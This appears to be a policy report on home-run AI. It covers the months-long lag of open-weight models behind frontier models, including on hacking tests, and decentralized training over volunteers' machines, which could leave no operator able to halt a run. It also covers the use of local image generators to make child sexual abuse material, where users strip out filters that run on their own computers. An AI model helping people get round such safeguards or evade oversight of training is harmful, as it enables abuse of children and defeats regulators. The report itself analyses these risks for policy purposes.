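Closed models can also be further ahead than any of these comparisons of released models suggest. Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models.

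### Long tasks

A model that answers single questions well may still fail at a job that takes hundreds of steps. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested hacking ability on short and long tasks. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. The long task was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

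DeepSeek V4-Pro fell further behind. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the long attack it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't among the best at hacking even when new. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. A model may also get stuck because it lacks a particular hacking skill, rather than because it can't keep a long plan going.

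Other studies of agents and cyber skills find similar lags:

- Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, used tests of programming, web research and office work. Open models passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after 6.
- The Decoder reports a lag of about 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, which rated hacking ability by how long the same tasks take people.
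- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber skills at 6 to 7 months in October 2026.

Cloutier and colleagues preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, even though the open model Kimi K3 scored higher in the tests they chose. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

Most of the open models in these studies are far too large for a gaming card. If small size adds another three months to the lag, as the index suggests, models run at home would be roughly 8 to 10 months behind the frontier on long tasks. The lag could easily be longer, since small errors add up over a long task.

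### Ten thousand agents at home

The lag concerns access to one copy of a model, but some of the most impressive results of 2026 came from running many copies at once. Live Science reported that in September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, for a total of about 880,000 agent-hours.

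The number of home machines needed for this depends mainly on the model. If an RTX 5090 runs the 17 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B and needs 2 GB for other software, the remaining 13 GB of memory can hold six 8-bit caches of 65,536 tokens each, one per agent. To write one token for every agent, the card has to read the weights and all six caches, about 30 GB. Each agent can therefore write at most 60 tokens per second.

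A 16 GB card can hold a smaller version of the model and one agent with about 32,000 tokens of text. The best comparison for a model closer to the frontier is Meta's Muse Spark Open, running on four M5 Ultra Macs.

| Model | Hardware | Agents it runs | Needed for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | One RTX 5090 | 6 | 1,700 cards |
| Qwen3.8-27B | One 16 GB card | 1 | 10,000 cards |
| Muse Spark Open | Four M5 Ultra Macs with 256 GB each | 1 | 40,000 Macs |

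These figures assume the machines run continuously for 88 hours. If owners lent them for eight hours a day, the job would take 11 days. The 40,000 Macs would cost about $440 million. If a hundred agents shared each group of four, only 400 Macs would be needed, but each agent would be much slower.

The 10,000 agents would need only a small fraction of the roughly 41 million gaming cards that have 16 GB. Slow home connections would be much less of a problem than in training, because each machine holds a complete model and the agents need to exchange only text. Ability is the harder problem, since 10,000 copies of a much weaker model might never find the proof. The table covers only the hardware needed to run that many agents.

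Data centers can also run far more agents than homes can. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI alone had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", each doing as much as a person on the tasks AI could handle. The estimate ranged from 400,000 to 300 million. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives a newer upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist worldwide if they run on cheap models. One agent on each of the 41 million cards would equal about 2% of that number.

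Homes hold a shrinking share of the world's computing power, and their share of the capacity to run agents is probably shrinking even faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold.

### The falling cost of a given score

The cost of running a model at a given level of ability is also falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest model that could reach each score at different dates, on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 per question with an OpenAI model. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached that score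 for $0.0004 per question.

The price of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, part of the fall comes from lower profit margins, which doesn't help someone running a model at home.

Other methods give much smaller figures. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold per year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked prices across 86 providers, adjusted them for model quality, and found that they only about halved each year. It also found that the cost of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens. The result depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu excluded those that may have been in the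 models' training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated rate of price decline changed by two-thirds.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 13-fold figure applies to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that passes a fixed test, which many models can already do. Zhu's cost per task better reflects what someone pays for finished work from a model that reasons at length. Home users gain mainly from smaller models that match earlier scores, which let a graphics card bought years ago do more. Data centers can run many more copies of the same models, so cheaper answers don't close the gap in scale.

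### Restricting an ability after it appears

If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed frontier model in January, then based on these studies, an open-weight model will probably have it between May and August, and one that fits on a gaming card between July and the following January. If private tests are a better guide, both ranges would shift several months later.

A government that starts writing a rule only when the ability appears in a frontier model therefore has little time, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. A rule that takes effect 18 months later could still ban particular uses, but people would already have copies on their own machines. To prevent that, the rule would have to take effect within a few months, or be written in advance and apply as soon as the ability appears.

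The lag depends not only on home hardware but also on someone training small models, usually in a data center, and publishing their weights. A rule on training or release could make the lag much longer. Some home-size models were trained with more compute than the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that training took 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen3-32B and 2.3 × 10^24 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. But Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model of nearly the same size, took only 6.5 × 10^23, which the treaty would allow. In July 2025 an updated version of that model had the highest combined score of any home-size model in Epoch AI's study.

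A short lag is still useful if governments and companies use it to improve their defenses. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. For hacking, the lag was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and had shrunk to 4 to 7 months by mid-2026.

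## Training a model over the internet on volunteers' machines

Most models that people run at home were trained in a company's data center. Volunteers have also begun to train language models together over the internet, which is called decentralized training. The largest of these runs used about a thousandth as much computation as training the best models of 2025, and its participants used data-center chips, not gaming cards.

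### Protein simulation and model training

Folding@home is the largest volunteer computing project so far. Its software runs on computers that volunteers leave switched on, and it simulates how proteins move to help researchers look for drugs. In spring 2020, when many people joined to study the coronavirus, the project reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That was more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) count about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors at the peak, and say the GPUs supplied about 94% of the speed.

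Protein simulation suits volunteers' computers because researchers need many separate simulations. Each computer receives a starting position for the atoms, calculates how they move from there, and sends back the result hours or days later, without needing anything from the other computers in the meantime. If a computer drops out, the server gives its job to another.

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a machine that works alone for a week is improving an outdated model. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes a project that avoided this problem by having GPUs take turns, but because only one GPU works at a time, extra volunteers don't make training faster.

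Many machines can still train at once if, like the linked Macs, each holds a full copy of the model and they average their gradients at every step. Epoch AI worked out how long this would take for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, if each machine had a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second:

- 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per batch = about 235,000 steps
- 2 × 671 billion weights × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second = about 8 days per step
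- 235,000 steps × 8 days = about 5,000 years

The factor of 2 accounts for each machine sending its gradients and receiving the average. Over the same connection, the machines can synchronize a model of only about 600 million weights in ten minutes.

Large companies also train models across several of their own data centers, linked by fast fiber-optic cables. Kryś and colleagues treat that as a separate case because a single company still controls every machine.

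### Synchronizing less often

DiLoCo, a method from 2023, lets each machine take many training steps on its own before exchanging data with the others. All machines start from the same weights and train on different text for, say, 500 steps. Each then shares the change in its weights. The machines average these changes, apply the average to the starting weights, and repeat the process. Exchanging data only every 500 steps cuts the 5,000 years to about ten.

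The copies diverge while they train separately, which makes the averaged model somewhat worse. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one machine to eight hurt the model as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computation as a data center to produce an equally good model. The sixfold figure is only a rough guide because it is extrapolated so far from eight machines.

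### Sending smaller updates

The machines can also compress the updates they send. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the traffic by a factor of four, and leaving out the smallest changes saves much more. Each machine adds the changes it left out to its next update, so small changes in the same direction add up until they are large enough to send.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined these measures to train a model with 72 billion weights. Their program divides each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position:

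- full block: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits
- compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits, or 146 times less

The machines exchanged updates every 30 steps, bringing the total reduction in traffic to about 4,400-fold. By the same arithmetic, the time for DeepSeek-V3 would fall from 5,000 years to a little over one. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes another way to shrink updates. The company's system transforms them mathematically and sends only whether each number is positive or negative, which made the updates more than three times smaller.

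Compression makes each update less accurate, and adding the omitted parts later only partly corrects this. Epoch AI considers the loss of accuracy modest, but notes that developers have not tested many of these techniques together or at large scale.

Neither remedy reduces the memory each participant needs, because everyone still trains a complete copy of the model. At 16 bytes per weight, training 72 billion weights takes about 1,150 GB, the combined memory of 36 RTX 5090s. Lidin and colleagues therefore expected each participant to provide a server with at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-center chips newer than the H100, so someone with one gaming card could not take part.

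### Splitting the model across machines

Gaming cards can take part in training if each holds only some of the model's layers. The company Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, this way in May and June 2026. It split the model's 32 layers into seven stages of four to six layers, and each machine held one stage. Every piece of text passed through one machine per stage, and the error then passed back through the same machines in reverse order. Two Macs linked by a cable can split a model in the same way, but these machines were connected over the internet.

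Training also sends far more data between stages than generating text does, because it handles thousands of tokens at once. For 4,096 tokens, each stage outputs 4,096 × 5,120 numbers, or 671 million bits. Sending that at 200 megabits per second takes 3.4 seconds, while a machine needs only about 0.3 seconds for its calculations, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026).

The solution was to build the model so that its layers can add only combinations of about 51 fixed patterns, each 5,120 numbers long. For each token, the sending machine transmits how much of each pattern the output contains, which takes about 51 numbers instead of 5,120. The receiving machine already has the patterns, so it can rebuild the output exactly. This cuts the transfer time to about 0.03 seconds, not counting network delays.

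Several machines held copies of each stage, and these copies had to stay similar. Every 20 steps, the machines averaged 5% of their weights while training continued, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps.

Larger models make this kind of splitting easier. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data sent between stages but quadruples the arithmetic, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. But larger models can also need more stages, and each extra stage adds a network delay.

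Pluralis-8B ended up only slightly worse at predicting its training text than a comparison model trained on one cluster. The comparison model had the same restriction on its layers and the same sparse averaging, so the result measures the harm from slow and unreliable machines, but not any harm from the restriction itself. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that earlier Pluralis research found that models with the restriction performed similarly to ordinary models at this size.

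The machines also processed only 63% as much text per unit of rated arithmetic speed as a cluster of H100s, and they needed fairly reliable connections. In tests with a smaller model, Avraham and colleagues found that learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed each averaging round.

In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) gave each block of layers its own training target, so the machines don't have to send error signals to each other. In a small test, the assembled model had a loss of 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for a model trained the ordinary way. But in a simulation of slow connections, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time.

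### Volunteers who only generate answers

Reinforcement learning can be split across volunteers' machines almost as easily as protein simulation. Each machine downloads the current weights, writes answers to a set of problems and uploads them. A data center uses the scored answers to adjust the weights. The volunteers' machines don't need to communicate with each other. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* reports that writing answers often takes more than 90% of the running time.

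Miahi used 14 Macs in four countries to train a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion weights to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers. The model's share of correct answers rose from 29% to 63%. One of the Macs was Miahi's own laptop, which stayed usable during the run.

The Macs needed a new version of the model about every ten minutes. At 8 bits per weight, each version was 9 GB, which would have taken about 12 minutes to download at a typical 100 megabits per second. But each training step changes the weights so little that about 99% of them still round to the same 8-bit value. Sending only the remaining 1% reduces the download to about 90 MB, which takes seven seconds.

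The main drawback is that volunteers' machines generate answers with an older version of the model than the one being trained. Training on outdated answers can make a model unstable, so Miahi limited the lag to three versions. Using smaller batches also kept the answers more up to date, but the Macs then generated fewer tokens per second than they could have.

This method needs an already trained model to start from, and it still needs a data center. In Miahi's run, one B200 GPU did all the training, and 14 Macs were enough to keep it busy.

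### Home cards and rented chips

The "volunteers" or "nodes" in reports on decentralized training can often be anything from a gaming PC to a rented server with eight data-center chips. The table lists the main runs. Where the developers give no total for the computation, the table shows 6 FLOP × weights × tokens, since training takes about three times the 2 FLOP per weight per token needed to run a model.

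| Run | Weights | Text | Computation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Data-center chips: up to 112 H100s |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning only | – | More than 800 nodes generating answers |
| Node0-7.5B (2025) | 7.5 billion | 37 billion tokens | 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP | More than 1,700 consumer-grade cards, at home or rented |
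| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Data-center chips: about 17 participants at a time, with at least 8 B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | About 60 outside machines at a time, of which 49% had gaming cards in late May and 40% in late June, plus 44 run by Pluralis |
| Pluralis-13B (2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion tokens | 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP | Mixed home and rented machines |

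The company Prime Intellect ran both INTELLECT projects. INTELLECT-1 synchronized every 100 steps, after about 38 minutes of work. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, it scored 32.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Epoch AI compares its overall ability to that of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, which took a similar amount of computation to train.

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model. Its weights take up 64 GB at 16 bits, so a single gaming card could not have run it uncompressed. The count of 800 nodes does not separate home machines from servers. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. They leave open whether decentralized training caused this, because much other work on reinforcement learning has similar flaws.

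Covenant-72B is the largest of these models and was the first near this size that anyone could help train without approval. It answered 67.1% of MMLU questions correctly, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text, but it did worse on some other tests. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Import AI's *ImportAI 449* also likens Covenant-72B to models of 2023 or 2024. Covenant-72B's chat version got 63.9% on the GSM8K math problems, while the Qwen2.5 model that Morris and colleagues used, which is about a tenth of the size at 7 billion weights, started at 76%. The problems may have been posed differently in the two tests.

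Node0-7.5B came closest to training on a true crowd of gaming cards, but it trained on very little text and its connections failed often. Snewin reports that some machines could average their updates with only a tenth of the others in their group. Some of the cards may also not have been in people's homes. Spheron's *Pluralis Node0-7.5B* explains how to join the run with a GPU rented from Spheron, and lists the A100 and H100 data-center chips as suitable.

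At least half of the 330 outside machines used to train Pluralis-8B were probably servers or large workstations, including some with gaming cards. The median machine had 504 GB of system memory, about twice as much as a consumer PC can take, and a download speed of 703 megabits per second. Gaming cards (RTX 4090s and 5090s) were in 55% of the machines, workstation cards in 23%, and the L40S, a data-center card, in 22%. Participants may have rented many of the machines, since Pluralis' *What is Agora?* says that the company's runs combine home GPUs with cloud machines and GPUs from online marketplaces.

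Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. Its share was 92% when outsiders had just begun to join, according to Pluralis's dashboard. Later, its 24 machines in the first and last stages provided 30% of the total. If its 20 machines in the other stages were equally fast, the company still supplied slightly more than half. All the machines together were rated at about 40 H100-equivalents, and at 63% efficiency they trained the model about as fast as 25 H100s in one data center would have.

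### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the training of the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that at those rates the gap would close in five and a half years, in 2031. It considers larger decentralized runs technically feasible but doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

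The runs of 2026 suggest slower growth than that. The largest runs Epoch AI counted used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so 20-fold growth would have meant a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the limit on training runs in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, and the two later Pluralis runs were much smaller.

In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* reported that Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, had left the cryptocurrency network that hosted its run. The remaining participants planned a larger run, training a model with a trillion weights in about four weeks. They announced this while US regulators were considering an investment fund based on the network's currency, so they had a reason to sound ambitious.

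Decentralized networks may also have started further behind than Epoch AI thought. It estimated that Covenant AI's network ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than the largest data centers. But Lidin and colleagues report that 20 participants processed about 236 million tokens in each 21-minute round. For a model with 72 billion weights, that works out to 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which would make the network almost 4,000 times slower than the largest data centers.

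### Folding@home and Bitcoin as comparisons

To estimate how large decentralized training could become, Epoch AI looked at two existing networks. At Folding@home's peak speed, 100 days of training would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a one-gigawatt AI data center that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these examples, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

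The Folding@home figure assumes that the machines would train a model at full speed, and Kryś and colleagues warn against carrying its FLOP/s over to AI, because the calculations are so different. On the other hand, gaming cards have become much faster since 2020. Suppose 280,000 people each lent an RTX 5070 day and night for 100 days, and the cards reached 24% of their rated speed, as the machines did in the Pluralis-8B run:

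- 280,000 × 62 trillion FLOP/s = 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s × 24% × 100 days = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP
- 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ 6 for the loss from using so many machines = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 took to train. A crowd as large as Folding@home's could therefore perhaps train a model comparable to those of early 2025, and better training methods might improve on that. It would need only a tiny fraction of the world's gaming cards. But the calculation is optimistic, because an RTX 5070 has 12 GB of graphics memory and Pluralis-8B required at least 24 GB, along with 80 GB of system memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second.

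The comparison with Bitcoin is about money, since Bitcoin's machines cannot train a model. Their chips can only guess numbers until one passes a mathematical test. Each guess is independent, so the machines' owners, called miners, don't need fast connections to each other. Anyone can check a winning guess almost instantly, and the network pays the winner automatically. A training update is much harder to check, and no comparable source of income exists for it yet.

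Bitcoin's history also suggests that paying for computing work would not favor home computers. People once mined on their own PCs, but warehouses of specialized chips displaced those PCs by doing more work for the same electricity. AI training has a similar imbalance: at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 38 RTX 3060s that match one H100 use about $26 of electricity a day, compared with about $3 for the H100. An open network that pays for useful work would therefore attract mainly people with data-center chips, as Covenant AI's did.

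### What would persuade owners to join

Some people join for the sake of the project. Pluralis-8B had 176 known operators and could have had more, but Pluralis admitted only about 60 machines at a time. Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 404 never got in. Folding@home had far more volunteers, but it grew that large during a pandemic, when people could see why the work mattered. Training a language model is a less obviously appealing cause, especially when anyone can download a better one for free. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralized training to matter more if companies stop publishing their models' weights.

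Covenant AI's network paid its participants in cryptocurrency. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced the payment system, Gauntlet, and described its use in training a model with 1.2 billion weights. A checking program applies a participant's update to the model and measures how much better the model predicts a sample of text. Participants earn more for larger improvements. To catch people who copy others' updates, the program also compares the improvement on each participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24 participants were submitting updates at any time, and the system used updates from about 17 of those participants.

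These payments depend on the value of the currency, because the finished model brings in no money by itself. Covenant AI published the weights for anyone to use, so participants can't charge for access.

Pluralis wants to pay contributors with shares in the model. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposes allocating these shares according to each contributor's work and paying their holders when others use the model. This works only if nobody can copy the whole model, so each participant may hold only a part. Each outside contributor to Pluralis-8B held only one of the model's seven stages. But Pluralis had machines in all seven and saved copies of their weights, so it could assemble the complete model.

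The runs so far have also had operators or suppliers that a government could order to stop. A Pluralis server decided which machines could join Pluralis-8B and had to renew their credentials regularly. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage from Cloudflare, a US company. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralized, though some developers were aiming for that. If they succeed, no single operator could halt a run, which is called the "No-Off Problem" in the 2024 proposal. In September 2026 Pluralis moved closer to full decentralization with Pluralis-13B, whose participants' machines sent their results directly to each other instead of through central machines.

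## Locally run image generators and child sexual abuse material

On August 22, 2022, the London company Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Anyone could download it and run it on a gaming PC. By March 2023, people on hidden web forums were sharing a guide to making child sexual abuse images with a mainstream image generator, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026). Such images are probably the best-documented serious harm from AI models that people can run at home. The evidence clearly shows that people make them and that the problem has grown, but hardly any counts separate images made on private machines from those made through online services.

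### Two gigabytes of weights

Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes some at each step, guided by a text description, until a picture is left. A 512-by-512-pixel picture has 786,432 color values. To reduce computation, the program works on a compressed version of 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer, and expands it into a full picture at the end.

Stable Diffusion has about 1.1 billion weights, which take up a little over 2 GB at 16 bits each, so it fits easily on a gaming card with 8 GB of memory. By comparison, Qwen3.8-27B needs 17 GB even at 4 bits per weight. Going by Steam's survey, nearly 100 million gaming cards have at least 8 GB.

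Generating one picture in 50 steps takes very roughly 80 trillion FLOP. An RTX 3060 could do that in about three seconds at its rated speed, but would take somewhat longer in practice. Memory bandwidth matters much less than it does for a language model with one user, because the card uses each weight many times per step, for different parts of the picture.

Stability AI needed a data center to train the model, but the training didn't take much computation. It took about 150,000 hours on A100 chips, which is at most 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a sixth of the limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues.

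### Hosted services and downloaded copies

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers receives every request, so it can refuse some, check each picture before sending it, keep logs and close accounts. If a filter fails, the company can fix it for all users at once or switch the model off. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material to a national hotline when they become aware of it.

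Stable Diffusion came with a filter too, but it ran on the user's own computer, so Stability AI could not stop people from removing it. Nobody else sees the requests, and there is no account to close. Gupta (2024) describes how simple software lets anyone with a laptop set up such models and fine-tune them, usually with low-rank adapters like those used for language models.

A developer can make the next version of a model safer, but users can keep running the older ones. Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, and many users stayed with older versions. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, proposed withdrawing the older versions as far as possible, and told Fortune (2023) that legitimate sites could stop offering them for download. In August 2024 the company that had published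 the most popular older version deleted its official download page. By then the weights had been public for almost two years, and other people's copies stayed available.

### Abuse images in the training data

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on images from LAION-5B, a German nonprofit's list of more than 5 billion links to captioned images on the web. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched part of that list for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

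The search relied mainly on hashes, short codes calculated from pictures. Child-protection groups keep hashes of known abuse images, so researchers can look for matches without viewing or storing the pictures. Thiel's team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). The team found more than 3,000 suspected abuse images, and child-protection experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024).

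The 32 million entries were less than 1% of the dataset, and SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) notes that the rest probably contained many more abuse images. Thiel's count can't be scaled up to estimate the total, because he concentrated on entries that LAION's software had already marked as probably explicit. Hash matching also misses any image that no child-protection group has recorded.

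The finding showed that people had built popular models partly from records of real children's abuse, but not that those few thousand pictures gave the models their ability to produce more. An image generator can combine things it learned from separate pictures, so a model trained without any abuse images could still be open to this misuse if it had learned from adult pornography.

LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023 and released a version in August 2024 with thousands of links removed. Anyone training a new model can use the new version, but the change didn't affect models already on people's computers. Thiel told 404 Media that people who had downloaded the full original dataset still had the abuse material.

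### Six years' worth of headlines from three years of counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, published its first report on AI images in October 2023. Its analysts studied one hidden forum for a month, where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images. Of the 11,108 images the analysts assessed, almost 3,000 broke UK law. The analysts also read users' messages to each other and reported that offenders could download everything they needed and then work offline. This is some of the most direct evidence about local tools, but it comes from a single forum.

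The IWF's yearly counts cover AI images and videos that its analysts come across in their ordinary work. In 2025 they identified 8,029 realistic ones, 14% more than in 2024, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,440, as the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives separate figures for still images. Together these produce the following table, in which the 2024 image count is the total minus the videos:

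| Period | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,512 | 3,440 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | – |

The first half of 2026 brought 40% more AI images than all of 2025, as headlines reported that October. But 2025 was a low year for still images, with about a third fewer than in 2024. The 2026 figure still points to a large increase, because at that pace the full year would bring about 12,600 images, well above the 2024 total.

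The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) also counts reports, each of which is a web page that may contain one image or thousands. Reports containing realistic AI material rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, according to the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), while the number of images and videos rose by only 14%. The definitions seem to vary, since the IWF's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’* (2025) gives a figure of 199 reports for the first ten months of 2024, more than the later figure for the whole year.

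None of these numbers measures how much material people produce. The IWF counts only what its analysts can find, which excludes images that stay on the maker's computer. In 2024, it found 99% of its AI material on the open web, according to Computing's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images on internet reaching “tipping point”*. The totals may also omit AI images that analysts mistook for photographs. Analysts used to recognize AI images by their overly polished look, but the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this no longer worked reliably in 2025.

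A finished picture seldom shows whether a gaming PC or a company's server produced it, so neither the yearly counts nor reports from children can separate the two. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). The reports include pictures altered with ordinary editing software.

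### A million reports to the US hotline

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the US hotline, received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025.

Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images while screening data for training its AI models, so most reports did not concern newly made images. The category also covers users who upload abuse images to a chatbot or ask it for them. The total can therefore rise because a company has begun searching more thoroughly.

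These figures are almost useless for measuring local image generation, because the reports come mainly from online companies. Image generators on home computers don't send reports, so a local user appears in the hotline's AI count only after uploading or sending the material somewhere. If every offender moved from hosted services to local models, the count might well fall.

### Downloadable models of real people

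The best evidence about local tools comes from counting the models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) searched two popular model-sharing sites for image models that people had adapted to imitate a particular real person. It used metadata, such as titles, descriptions and download counts, and did not need to generate any images.

Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 image models made to imitate real people, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022, or about 430 per model. Of the people imitated, 96% were women, and many of the models' descriptions suggested a sexual purpose. Most of the models were adapters, and the researchers note that someone can train one in about 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

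The study shows that a large public supply of deepfake models existed and that making one takes very little computing power. It covered deepfakes in general, though, and didn't measure child abuse images. Download counts also don't show what people made or how many people downloaded the models, since one person can download hundreds of files. For abuse models, the government's factsheet describes an anonymous web page with links to adapted models of 128 named victims, and offenders selling such models to each other for large profits.

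In May 2025, the site that hosted most of the 35,000 models announced that it would remove every model of an identifiable real person. The Oxford Internet Institute (2025) expected this to cover all the models in the study. Pressure from payment companies was a major reason for the decision. The site had been tightening its rules to satisfy them, but its card processor still dropped it that month because of the explicit material it hosted.

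The ban made the models harder to find, but it could not remove copies that people had already saved. In July 2025, reporters found more than 5,000 of the removed models on another site, where users had uploaded them again. That is equal to about one-seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted. Payment companies have no such influence over people who share files for free.

### Laws against making and owning the tools

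British law prohibits making, possessing or sharing child abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but until 2026 it did not specifically prohibit image generators adapted to produce them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on April 29, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply such a generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. Under the Act, a generator can be a program, a data file or an online service, so a small adapter file can count.

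The offence applies only to tools made or adapted for this purpose. A person with an ordinary image generator on a gaming PC commits no offence, and neither does the company that developed it. A website that unknowingly stores an illegal model is safe from prosecution if it removes the file promptly after learning what it is. People who receive a model without asking for it have a defence if they don't keep it for an unreasonable time.

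In late August 2026 the official text still marked the offence as not in force anywhere in the UK. Under the Act's commencement section, a minister decides when most of its provisions take effect, and only some of them did so on June 29, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Separate new offences deal with "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images. The Home Office's police guidance *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, covers those offences but not the one for child abuse models.

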